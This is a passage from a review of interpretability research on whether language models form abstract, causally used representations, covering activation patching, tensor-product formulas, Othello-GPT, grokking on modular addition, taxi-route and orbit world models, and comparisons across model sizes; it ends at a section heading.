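The slots suggest that the model answers "Who is Beth's mother?" by using the name "Beth" to look up her slot, following the link to her mother's slot, and looking up the name attached to it. Because attention retrieves information by matching queries to keys and adding up the corresponding values, earlier layers would then need names in the keys, and later layers would need them in the values. Qin and colleagues kept the names only in early keys and late values, removing them elsewhere by averaging over many texts with different names. The models could still answer, but they could not when the names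 were kept only in early values and late keys.

In Gemma 3 27B, about 200 keys and values, roughly 1% of the total, were enough to support the answers. The researchers then replaced only the values that supply the name "Alice" with those for "Daisy". The model still named Beth as Alice's daughter but now named Daisy as Beth's mother, and no family tree fits both answers. This result is strong evidence for the proposed procedure, which predicts this combination when few other explanations would.

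The experiment also shows why null results are hard to interpret. At some stages of the search, the researchers had kept one set of these keys and values and removed the names from another, though either set alone was enough for the model to answer correctly. Someone who removed names from only one set would have seen the answers stay correct and might have concluded that the model didn't use that set.

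### Replacing whole inputs with a formula

Sentences and computer programs need structures with more than three slots. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether one formula could replace all of the activations for an input.

The formula has to solve what cognitive scientists call the binding problem. If the activation for "cats chase dogs" were just the sum of three word vectors, "dogs chase cats" would have the same activation. The researchers instead pair each word with a role, such as subject or object, and multiply the two vectors. This product, the tensor product f ⊗ r, is a table that contains every entry of the word vector f times every entry of the role vector r. Adding up the tables gives the whole structure, and a matrix W and a constant vector b turn the result into an activation:

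E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

For example, suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). We can leave out the verb because it is the same in both sentences. The table for "cats chase dogs" has the rows (1, 3) and (2, 1), and the table for "dogs chase cats" has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). A plain sum of the two nouns would be (4, 3) for both sentences.

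In their method, DISCOVER, the researchers choose which roles to test, fit the vectors, W and b so that the formula comes as close as possible to the network's activations, and then run the network with the formula's output in place of those activations. They first tried it on small networks that reverse lists of letters. With roles that count positions from both ends of the list, the networks still reversed at least 99.98% of new lists correctly. They did poorly when every letter had the same role, which ignores order. This order-free version worked well only for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task where the original order doesn't matter.

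In seven large language models, the formula also approximated the activation at the full stop after a sentence well. The researchers measured this by training a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that activation, so the result shows that the structure can be decoded, but not that the models use it. Roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on grammar. The activation therefore seems to encode mainly the sequence of words, and this experiment offers little evidence that it encodes a hierarchy of phrases.

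They then tested whether OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b uses this structure in six tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting what a short program returns, and turning active sentences into passive ones. They replaced the model's activations at every layer for the whole input, except for wording shared by every example, and its behaviour remained largely unchanged. They also edited the structure. For the sentence "The clever doctor helped the lawyer", moving "clever" from the role of subject adjective to that of object adjective made the model behave as if it had read that the doctor helped the clever lawyer.

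As McCoy and colleagues point out, a good fit doesn't show that the network contains every distinction in the formula. A formula that counts positions from both ends would also fit a network that counts only from the left, because the extra information could go unused. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the network represents words in roles than that it uses any particular set of roles.

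The product in this formula and the addition that Qin and colleagues found can both describe the same model. They tested addition at tokens that each represent one person in one slot, where it works because no other name is in the same vector. Addition fails when one vector has to hold a whole sentence, since (cats + subject) + (dogs + object) equals (dogs + subject) + (cats + object). It is also a special case of the more general product formula.

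### Training a model towards an abstract geometry

If a role-swap vector works for every name, the steps from one role to the other are parallel. Neuroscientists have reported a similar geometry in the human hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) tested whether this geometry helps a language model make inferences.

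In Zeng and Wang's task, the model sees one of four nonsense words, such as "baf" or "teq", answers "left" or "right", and is told whether it was correct. At some point all the correct answers reverse without warning. A model that has inferred a hidden rule can reverse its answers for the other three words after one mistake, whereas a model that has learned each word separately has to make a mistake on every word before it adapts. Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if accuracy was above chance on the trial right after the first mistake.

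They then compared activations between sessions with and without inference. A probe trained to tell the two rules apart on one pair of words and tested on another pair scored 85.0% in sessions with inference and 75.4% in the others. In sessions with inference, the change in activations from one rule to the other was also more parallel across words. The words themselves could be decoded almost perfectly in both kinds of session. So successful inference was associated with a better representation of the hidden rule, but not of the words.

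Two changes in training made the models infer more often. Base models showed inference in 16.2% of sessions. Further training on text from similar games raised this to 76.1%, and the activations became more parallel although the training had not rewarded that. Zeng and Wang also trained models only to make these steps parallel, without training them to predict the game's text, and this raised the share of sessions with inference to 43.2%. Training the higher layers this way raised accuracy right after the first mistake by 20.6 percentage points, while training the lower layers raised it by only 4.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

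The improvement without practice at prediction is the more interesting result because it suggests that the geometry itself helps the model. But both methods change the model's weights, so they provide weaker evidence than editing one activation in a running model. Training the steps to be parallel requires information about which rule applies at each point, so it may simply teach the model to attend more to the rule. Comparing it with training that makes the rule easier to decode without making the steps parallel would help distinguish between the two explanations. Qin and colleagues did not change the weights, so their results don't have this problem.

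### Words that take on new meanings

A model can also form an abstract representation while it works through a problem. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model trained to write out long chains of reasoning. They tested it on Blocksworld, a puzzle about planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and on Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the usual terms with unrelated ones ("pick up" might become "attack"). QwQ solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles but only about a third of those in the original mystery version.

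The researchers made 14 more sets of replacement words and recorded the activations at these words as the model reasoned. Over several thousand tokens, the activations for the same action became more alike across the sets. To isolate an action's abstract meaning, the researchers took its average activation in each set, subtracted the average over all actions in that set, and averaged the results across sets. The vector for "pick up" should then reflect the action rather than a replacement word such as "attack".

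They then added such vectors from successful attempts to the model's activations at an early stage of its reasoning. They kept the length of each activation constant to rule out larger activations as the cause of any effect. From layer 20 onwards, vectors averaged over all the sets of words improved accuracy the most, followed by vectors from a single set and then random vectors. The improvement reached about ten percentage points for some sets but was smaller on average.

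In the first ten layers, however, even random vectors improved accuracy. The researchers suggest that any disturbance there weakens the ordinary meaning of words like "attack", which otherwise interferes with solving the puzzle. Without the random vectors as a control, they could have mistaken an improvement in these layers for evidence that the abstract vectors work there too. Comparing different kinds of vector is therefore more informative than measuring improvement over an unaltered model.

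Other tests show a limited effect. The researchers replaced the activations at the action words with abstract vectors, and the model did better when each action got its own vector than when they shuffled the vectors among the actions. It still solved a reasonable share of puzzles when every action got the same vector, so it must have other ways to tell the actions apart, perhaps from the surrounding text. Even with the best choice of layers, subtracting the refined vectors lowered accuracy by only 2.9 percentage points more than subtracting shuffled ones.

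QwQ's base model, which was not trained in long reasoning, developed much the same abstract activations when it read QwQ's reasoning. Steering the base model didn't noticeably improve its performance, because it could not handle such long texts. A model can therefore have the representation and still be unable to solve the puzzle. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested only one reasoning model on one kind of puzzle, so it is unclear how widely their results apply.

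### Concept vectors and function vectors

All these experiments are meant to find a state that is both abstract and used by the model. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka and colleagues tested whether a model's most abstract components are also the ones that drive its answers. They started with function vectors, which are built from the outputs of attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention step. When a model sees the examples "hot → cold" and "tall → short", the outputs of certain heads make it answer with opposites. Adding these outputs together gives a function vector that can make the model produce opposites in another text. Researchers choose the heads by their effect on the answer.

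Opiełka and colleagues instead used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to choose heads whose outputs stayed similar for the same concept when the format changed, for example from open questions to multiple choice. They call the sum of these outputs a concept vector. The two methods chose mostly different heads. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when they came from different formats, so they depended heavily on format. Function vectors steered the model better than concept vectors when the format stayed the same, but worse when the format or language changed.

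So the components with the largest effect on one type of question may be specific to that type, while the most stable components may hold a more abstract representation that contributes little to the answer in an ordinary case. The model has both, which fits the hypothesis that it uses some representations in only some tasks. Evidence that one component is abstract and that another is used therefore doesn't show that the model uses an abstract concept. The role-swap vector avoids this problem because the same vector passed tests of both abstraction and use, though mostly with questions in a single format.

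### When patching finds the wrong place

Many experiments replace only the part of an activation that lies along one direction, because the whole activation also contains too much unrelated information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this method can identify a direction that the model doesn't normally use, even when the output changes exactly as expected.

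Suppose, for example, that an activation has three numbers, and is (1, 0, 1) for a plural subject and (−1, 0, −1) for a singular one. Later layers ignore the first number and calculate a score by adding twice the second number to the third. The model writes "are" if the score is positive and "is" if it is negative. Since the second number is always 0, only the third affects the model's choice.

Now suppose an experimenter tests the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which doesn't involve the third number. Replacing the part of the plural activation along this direction with the corresponding part of the singular one gives (0, −1, 1). The score is 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, the same as for a singular subject. The model doesn't represent grammatical number along this direction, but the experimenter would conclude that it does. The first number varies with the subject but has no effect on the score, while the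 second could affect the score but never varies. Because the direction mixes the two, the replacement turns the variation in the first number into a change in the second, which changes the score.

The experimenter can check for this by keeping only the part of the direction that later layers respond to. Here that part is (0, 1, 0), and replacing the activation along it changes nothing, because the second number is 0 in both activations. The risk is greatest when an algorithm searches for the direction that changes the output most successfully, since (0.71, 0.71, 0) changes it as successfully as the correct direction, (0, 0, 1). Replacing the whole activation, as in the "Eve" experiment, avoids this problem because it leaves the second number at 0.

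### Matching a network to any algorithm

Researchers also use interventions to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. They map each step of the algorithm to part of the network's activations, change that part, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be, almost any algorithm will pass this test on almost any network.

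The program that adds one-digit numbers by looking them up in a table of 100 sums shows why. Its only internal state is the table cell it has selected, and it never calculates a carry. Suppose someone claims that it adds as children learn to, by working out the last digit and whether there is a carry. To test this, they can make a mapping that labels every cell with a last digit and a carry. To "add a carry" to 3 + 4, they move the program to a cell labeled with the same last digit, 7, and a carry, such as 9 + 8. The program then outputs 17, as the claim predicts, but the person who made the mapping worked out all the carries in advance.

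The trick works only under two conditions. Different inputs must lead to different internal states, because otherwise the mapping could not distinguish between sums. Every answer the algorithm might require must also have an internal state that produces it. The example fails the second condition in one case, since adding a carry to 4 + 5 should give 19, which is not in the table. Sutter and colleagues argue that we can expect real networks to meet such conditions. They also matched an algorithm perfectly to language models that had random weights and could not do the task.

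Experimenters usually guard against this by allowing only linear mappings. The carry then has to correspond to a direction, and the same step along that direction has to add a carry to every sum. If the 100 cells are scattered at random in a plane, no straight line will separate the 45 sums that have a carry from the 55 that don't. With more dimensions than examples, though, a linear mapping can fit almost any labels, so the experimenter also needs to test it on examples not used to fit it.

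A test that allows only linear mappings would miss a carry that the network calculates but stores in a way no single direction captures. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because there is no general rule for how complicated a mapping may be. Choosing linear mappings means assuming something like the linear representation hypothesis, which is one of the things researchers want to test.

This objection hardly affects the "Eve" experiment, where Qin and colleagues fitted no mapping, or the role-swap vector, which they got by subtraction. It applies more to DISCOVER, which fits many numbers to the network's activations. But DISCOVER's formula is too rigid to fit everything. In the networks that reverse lists, it failed with roles that count positions from the left. The 729 roles defined by a letter's neighbours also did worse than the 21 roles that count from both ends, even though having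 more roles gives the formula more freedom. And when McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, it still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject.

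## Small models trained on worlds whose rules are known

Most of these experiments start from a researcher's guess about what the right representation looks like. Nobody has a complete description of the world behind ordinary text, so a failed search may only mean that the guess was wrong. Games, street maps and planetary orbits can be described completely, so researchers can train a small network from scratch on records of such a system and compare its activations with the true state at every step. They also know all of the network's training data, which makes memorisation easier to rule out.

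### A board from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The record of a game lists only the squares played, such as C5 or E3, without the colours of the discs or the state of the board.

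In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer network, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, they trained another copy without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy's error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02%.

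Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% they misclassified on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at the network's best layer but about 26% on the untrained network, so the probe's hidden layer alone can't explain the low error.

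*Emergent World Representations* tested whether a network trained on Othello games uses the board state that a probe can read from its activations. The study altered the activations until the probe reported a different colour for one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 without the change. On boards that no legal game can produce, the change reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorised games can't explain that result, because no training game contains such a board.

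The linear probes failed because they were trained to classify squares by color rather than relative to the player about to move. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from that player's point of view. These reached 99.6% accuracy, while linear probes for black and white stayed at about 75%.

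For example, suppose one number in the activation is 1 if the disc on E6 belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and a second number is 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is then black at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the black cases from the white ones, but the first number alone separates "mine" from "yours".

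The new directions also made the intervention simpler. Adding one vector to the activations changed a disc's owner and reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are the obvious categories, because the rules of Othello treat both players alike. Researchers studying a concept like "justice" have no such rules from which to learn that they were looking for the wrong version of it.

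### One rule or hundreds

A person follows a game of Othello by updating the board after each move. Othello-GPT can't do this, because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has only eight layers for successive steps. It has to compute much of the board in parallel, and there is growing evidence that it does so with many small rules.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from earlier work that follows such a rule. If A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "the opponent's". This is reasonable because the opponent may have just flipped discs along that row. But it is wrong if the move flipped discs in another direction and the row contains some of the player's own discs, so other parts of the network have to correct it.

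Singh and colleagues searched for similar rules automatically. They tried to predict each neuron's activity from at most four successive yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In one of the later layers, this explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. They then switched off the neurons that respond to one pattern, such as a diagonal line that makes a certain move legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons are therefore fairly specific to their pattern, but the network must have other ways to find the move, since switching them off usually did not eliminate it.

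To a person, trapping a line of discs is one concept that applies anywhere on the board and in any direction. Othello-GPT seems to have many separate detectors for it. As discussed earlier, Yetman argued that only representation could explain what language models do, but this left open the possibility that they use rules of thumb. Othello-GPT has both, since rough rules write to a shared record of the board and other rules read from it.

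Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the board. Late in a game most empty squares are legal, so a shortcut that doesn't use the full board may be enough. Changing the board representation still changed the predictions in these positions, which suggests that the network combines the shortcut with the board representation. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% near the end. This is compatible with the figure of 0.01%, which counts only the top prediction.

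### Adding on a circle

Othello-GPT is too complicated for anyone to have traced all of its computation. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses a task small enough to make that possible. Given two numbers from 0 to 112, the network must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. In an example from Beckmann and Queloz, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. The network has a single layer and was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

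This network grokked, meaning that its accuracy on pairs outside the training set rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the data, long after it had got all the training pairs right. Nanda and colleagues then worked out that the network had learned to treat numbers as angles on a circle and add the angles.

An ordinary clock with 12 hours shows how this works. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270° and 4 is at 120°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

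cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 9 + 4, the first gives 0 × (−0.5) − (−1) × 0.87 = 0.87, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, which is 1 o'clock. To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate c, at angle C, by

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C.

The score is 1 for the correct answer, 0.87 for its neighbours 12 and 2, and −1 for 7, on the opposite side of the clock.

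With 113 numbers on the circle, the answers on either side of the correct one would score 0.998, too close to the correct answer's score of 1 to tell apart reliably. The network avoids this problem by going round the circle at several speeds at once. In the main experiment it used five speeds, which place consecutive numbers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps apart instead of one. If the scores from all five are weighted equally, the correct answer totals 5 and its neighbours total about −2.

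Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the computation. The network did no better than chance when they removed the five speeds, and slightly better than the intact network when they removed everything else. This is about as complete as evidence for an internal mechanism gets, because it covers the path from the input to the answer and leaves little of the network's performance for any other mechanism to explain.

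The researchers then measured the mechanism at earlier points in training. It grew gradually while accuracy on new pairs was still low, so anyone who tested only the answers would have missed it for most of that time. Accuracy improved suddenly later, as the network lost its memorised answers. Training included a penalty on large weights, and grokking did not occur without such a penalty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an explanation in which the memorised and general solutions compete, and the penalty favours whichever gets the right answers more efficiently. This explanation correctly predicted that a network can lose the general solution again.

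Even when the rules of a task are known, more than one computation can solve it. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes research in which networks learned modular addition by one of two algorithms, "Clock" or "Pizza". Both represent numbers as points on circles but combine them differently. A researcher who looked only for Clock could wrongly conclude that a network using Pizza had no general method.

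### Directions without a coherent map

Good predictions can also come from a much less orderly representation. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned taxi trips in Manhattan into lists of compass directions, each beginning with the start and the destination. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained three networks to predict the next turn, one on the shortest routes, another on routes that would be shortest if the streets had slightly different lengths, and a third on random walks.

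By the usual standards, all three networks had learned the map. Nearly every next turn they predicted was legal, and the first network found the shortest possible route for 97% of the trips it planned. But a model can predict legal moves without learning the rules. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random is right in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

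They therefore also tested whether the networks treated two routes to the same place as equivalent. Two taxis at the same corner with the same destination can follow exactly the same directions from there, however they arrived, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both. In a second test, they replaced some of a network's turns with other legal ones, as if roadworks had forced the driver to take a detour.

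| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds the intersection | Same continuations from the same place | Valid trips with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 8% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

For the network trained on shortest routes, a 1% chance of a detour at each turn reduced valid trips from 99% to 69%. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the third network's routes, but had to add streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors to perfect routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the network's mistakes.

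The continuation test is very strict. It counts a turn as accepted if its probability is above 1%, and a single disagreement is enough to fail a pair of routes. A pair would fail if one turn had a probability of 0.9% after one route and 1.1% after the other. Any other threshold would have the same problem. This strictness may explain why the third network failed half of these pairs but could still complete nearly every trip with detours.

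The detours are more convincing because they show a practical failure, but they test planning as well as the map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) changed the evaluation so that trips would not require longer planning than those in training. It also reports that making networks deeper improved results substantially, while making them wider hardly helped. The poor results may therefore partly reflect the networks' design rather than a limit on what networks can learn from prediction.

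Still, the table shows that a successful probe guarantees little. A probe could decode the current intersection from the first network 91% of the time, yet the network usually treated two routes to the same intersection differently. It must have been relying on something about the route as well as the location.

The training data made a similar difference in Othello. Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on random games passed their tests and handled detours. A network trained on championship games failed to recognise most pairs of openings that led to the same board, and broke down as soon as there were detours. Experts avoid most legal moves, so a network can predict their games without learning exactly which moves the rules allow. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) takes Othello training as evidence that language models can internalise rules and don't merely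 memorise patterns, but in Vafa and colleagues' tests this depended on the training games.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

A network might also contain the right structure without applying it to new problems. In the 17th century, Kepler could predict the planets' positions because he knew that their orbits are ellipses. Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and applied to other problems too. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits would also learn Newton's law.

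They trained a network with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. On systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it further to give the force between a planet and its sun, which in Newton's law is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. If the network had organised its predictions around masses and distances, it should have needed only a few examples. But when the researchers gave it the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor.

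In a larger version of the experiment with 10,000 solar systems, Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best matched the network's answers. It returned a different formula for each of five samples, including a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). For a comparison model that received the true masses, distances and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time. They conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the program always returns some formula, so the results could also mean that the network's answers follow no simple law.

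One weakness of the comparison is that the comparison model received each planet's mass, while the network saw only positions. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to move, so its orbit hardly depends on its own mass. The network may therefore have been unable to estimate that mass, even if it had learned the law of gravity. The missing masses can't be the whole explanation, though. A network that used an average mass for every planet should still have predicted a force that falls with the square of the distance, but only two of the five formulas contain the distance.

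The result also doesn't rule out that the network has an abstract representation of orbits. An ellipse is an abstract concept, and a network could rely on it without representing force. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, uses a narrower standard. It reserves the term "world model" for the simple mechanisms that explain events, and treats Kepler's ellipses as prediction only. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design did recover the law of gravity from orbits. Some of the structure that ordinary training fails to produce may therefore have to come from the design.

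They applied the same idea to Othello by giving every board a random label of 0 or 1 and training networks on a small number of labelled games. If two lists of moves lead to the same board, the network should give both the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one without that training scored 0.71.

This is consistent with the success of the linear probes because the two experiments measure different things. As in Yuan and Su's study of formats, a probe can find the feature it was trained to detect even if other information dominates the activation. A network that learns from a few examples may use any information in the activation that fits those examples, including the order of the moves.

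Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to output the whole board. The boards often contained mistakes, but frequently the mistakes didn't change which moves were legal, so the networks had kept enough of the board for the task they had trained on. Even the 99.6% accuracy of Nanda and colleagues' probes would leave at least one mistake on about 23% of boards if errors on the 64 squares were independent.

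### The same picture from different parts

The skull-drawing network described earlier is similarly disorganised. It learned by gradient descent to copy a picture, and *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* compares it with the network that first produced that picture. That earlier network came from Picbreeder, an experiment that evolved small networks without a fixed goal, and its internal structure is much more orderly.

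Networks of this kind can contain a unit that computes a bell curve from a pixel's horizontal position x. Its value is the same at x = 3 and x = −3, so whatever the network builds on it alone is symmetrical. One unit can therefore serve as the concept of symmetry for the whole face. The trained network lacks such a unit. The paper calls its representation "fractured" because the information for one concept is in disconnected pieces, and "entangled" because changing one thing also changes others that should be independent. When the researchers varied the weights, the orderly networks were much better at producing meaningful variations of the picture.

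In these terms, Othello-GPT's many detectors for trapped discs look fractured, while the addition network uses the same method for every pair of numbers. The difference should matter most where training examples are scarce, because a single mechanism can apply what was learned from other cases, while separate mechanisms must each be learned from their own few examples. The paper proposes that fractured representations may limit large language models too, but it offers its picture-drawing networks only as an analogy.

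### From small worlds to general text

Othello-GPT and the addition network are good evidence against the claim that training on prediction can produce only surface statistics. Othello-GPT came to depend on a representation of the board and the addition network on a circle, though neither was given these structures. The taxi and orbit networks are evidence against the opposite claim, that a model that predicts well must have the right structure. It is harder to say how often each outcome occurs in large language models, because their training differs from that of these small models in several ways.

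Models formed the most orderly internal maps and boards when trained on random routes and random games, which cover far more of what is possible than purposeful ones do. Text resembles championship games and shortest routes in that people write it for a purpose, but it is much more varied and describes the same events from many angles. A model may therefore represent family relationships well, because they turn up everywhere, and do poorly with something that people mention only in a few standard phrases.

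A network's size relative to its task could also matter. Othello-GPT has 25 million weights for one board game, which leaves plenty of room for separate rules. A language model has to fit chemistry, law and cookery into the same network, so it is under more pressure to share mechanisms. However, the addition network went through the same 3,800 or so examples 40,000 times, whereas large language models usually see most of their text only a few times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that grokking also occurs outside such algorithmic tasks, but that doesn't show that a language model would learn to represent "grandmother" that way.

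General text differs from these small worlds mainly in having no list of true states to compare with the activations. Researchers can get around this by describing a small world in a language model's prompt. In the taxi-route study, Vafa and colleagues did this with puzzles about three people in three seats. When two different sets of clues leave the same seating plans possible, a model should accept the same further statements after either set. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed all the seats, but it scored only 0.21 out of 1 on this test of consistency. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the test is as strict as it was for the taxi routes. The same approach would work with family trees. Researchers could describe one family in two ways, then check whether a current model accepts the same conclusions from both descriptions and whether its activations contain the same slots.

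## Whether the structure appears with scale

The small networks show that training can produce structure, but not whether larger language models have structure that smaller ones lack. To find out, researchers run the same test on models of several sizes, or on copies of one model saved at different points in training. They often conclude that concepts "emerge with scale". For a relation such as "grandmother of", this can mean four things:

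1. The relation becomes decodable, so a probe finds it in a large model's activations but not in a small one's.
2. It becomes more invariant. A probe trained on English sentences finds it in both models, but only in the large one does the same probe also work on French sentences and symbols.
3. The model starts to use it, so changing the activation along the right direction changes the large model's answers but not the small one's.
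4. The model applies it correctly to unfamiliar families, where a small model makes mistakes.

Growth in one of these doesn't imply growth in the others. For example, a probe may recover the relation equally well from a small model and a large one, even though only the large one answers correctly.

### Comparisons by model size

Three more studies compare models of different sizes. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) trained probes on 22 open models to read, on a four-grade scale, how strongly research supports a medical claim. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined which features Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for the same content in different languages. In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju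 and colleagues (2026) steered six models that process both images and text. The table combines their results with those of studies described earlier. Sizes are in billions of weights.

| What might grow | Measure | Models | Change with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Sorting events by plausibility on new datasets (Lepori and colleagues) | 11 models, 0.1 to 13 | Clearly better from 2 up |
| Decodable | AUROC for the grade of clinical evidence (Tayebi Arasteh) | Qwen3 at 0.6, 14 and 32 | 0.757, 0.704, 0.725 |
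| Invariant | Correlation of activations with concept across formats (Yuan and Su) | Five models, 1.6 to 8 | 0.100 to 0.200, highest at 7 |
| Invariant | Share of features common to several languages (Lindsey and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model | More than doubles |
| Invariant | Similarity to the arrangement of concepts in Llama 3 70B (Xu and colleagues) | 66 other open models | Mostly rises |
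| Used | Predictions that survive replacing a formula's activation with an English sentence's (Yuan and Su) | Five models, 1.6 to 8 | No trend, 65% to 73% |
| Used | Best success rate in steering towards abstract concepts (Deng and colleagues) | Qwen3-VL, 8 and 32; Gemma 3, 4 and 27 | 0.174 to 0.160; 0.304 to 0.360 |
| Used | Spread of that steering effect over the layers (Deng and colleagues) | The same four models | 0.299 to 0.411; 0.307 to 0.410 |
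| Applied | Inferring unstated relations (Qin and colleagues) | 11 models, 0.6 to 70 | Reliable above about 10 |
| Applied | Match with people's ratings of nouns (Chlapanis and colleagues) | 21 models, some of estimated size | Rises, best r = 0.76 |
| Applied | Match with people's free associations (Chlapanis and colleagues) | The same 21 models | No reliable rise, best r = 0.37 |

### Where larger models do better

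The clearest threshold is in how well models apply relations. In most of the settings Qin and colleagues tested, only models with more than about ten billion weights reliably worked out relations the text had left unstated, such as that Alice is Carol's grandmother, without worked examples or special training. As noted earlier, the "Eve" experiment can't show whether the smaller models lack the underlying representation.

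Lepori and colleagues found that difference vectors for plausibility transferred to new datasets much better in models with at least two billion weights than in smaller ones. In the smaller models, sentence probability separated probable events from inconceivable ones better than the vectors did. No single direction seemed to cover two kinds of nonsense, illustrated by baking a cake inside a sigh and a laptop buying a teacher. However, four of the six smaller models are versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, while all the larger ones are from 2024. Some of the gap may therefore be due to better training rather than size.

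The order in which the distinctions appeared is more convincing. As models got larger, inconceivable events separated from all the others first, then impossible events from probable ones, then improbable from probable, and finally improbable from impossible. Lepori and colleagues found the same order across layers and during the training of a single model, OLMo 2 7B, where differences between model families can't explain it. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) found a similar order in the sentence probabilities of an earlier OLMo model as it trained, but no substantial difference between models of different sizes. So larger models may separate these categories better in their activations even if their sentence probabilities don't show it.

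The evidence for invariance is weaker than it looks from the figures. Yuan and Su write that the concept signal strengthens with scale, from a correlation of 0.100 to 0.200. The lowest correlation is for GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI trained almost entirely on English, while a third of the test items are in Chinese or French. Only two of the five models belong to the same family, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, and their correlations differ by 0.024 (0.126 and 0.150). Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are nearly the same size, but their correlations differ by 0.035 (0.200 and 0.165).

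Probes that had to work across formats also improved between the two Qwen models, from 52.8% to 59.8%, but an intervention showed no such improvement. Yuan and Su replaced the last activation of an item in mathematical notation with the activation from its English version, and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. Between the two models, that share fell slightly, from 68% to 65%. When they put English activations into Python items, it fell from 22% to 19%. Replacing the whole activation also replaces information unrelated to the concept, so this test could miss a small gain in invariance.

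### Features shared across languages

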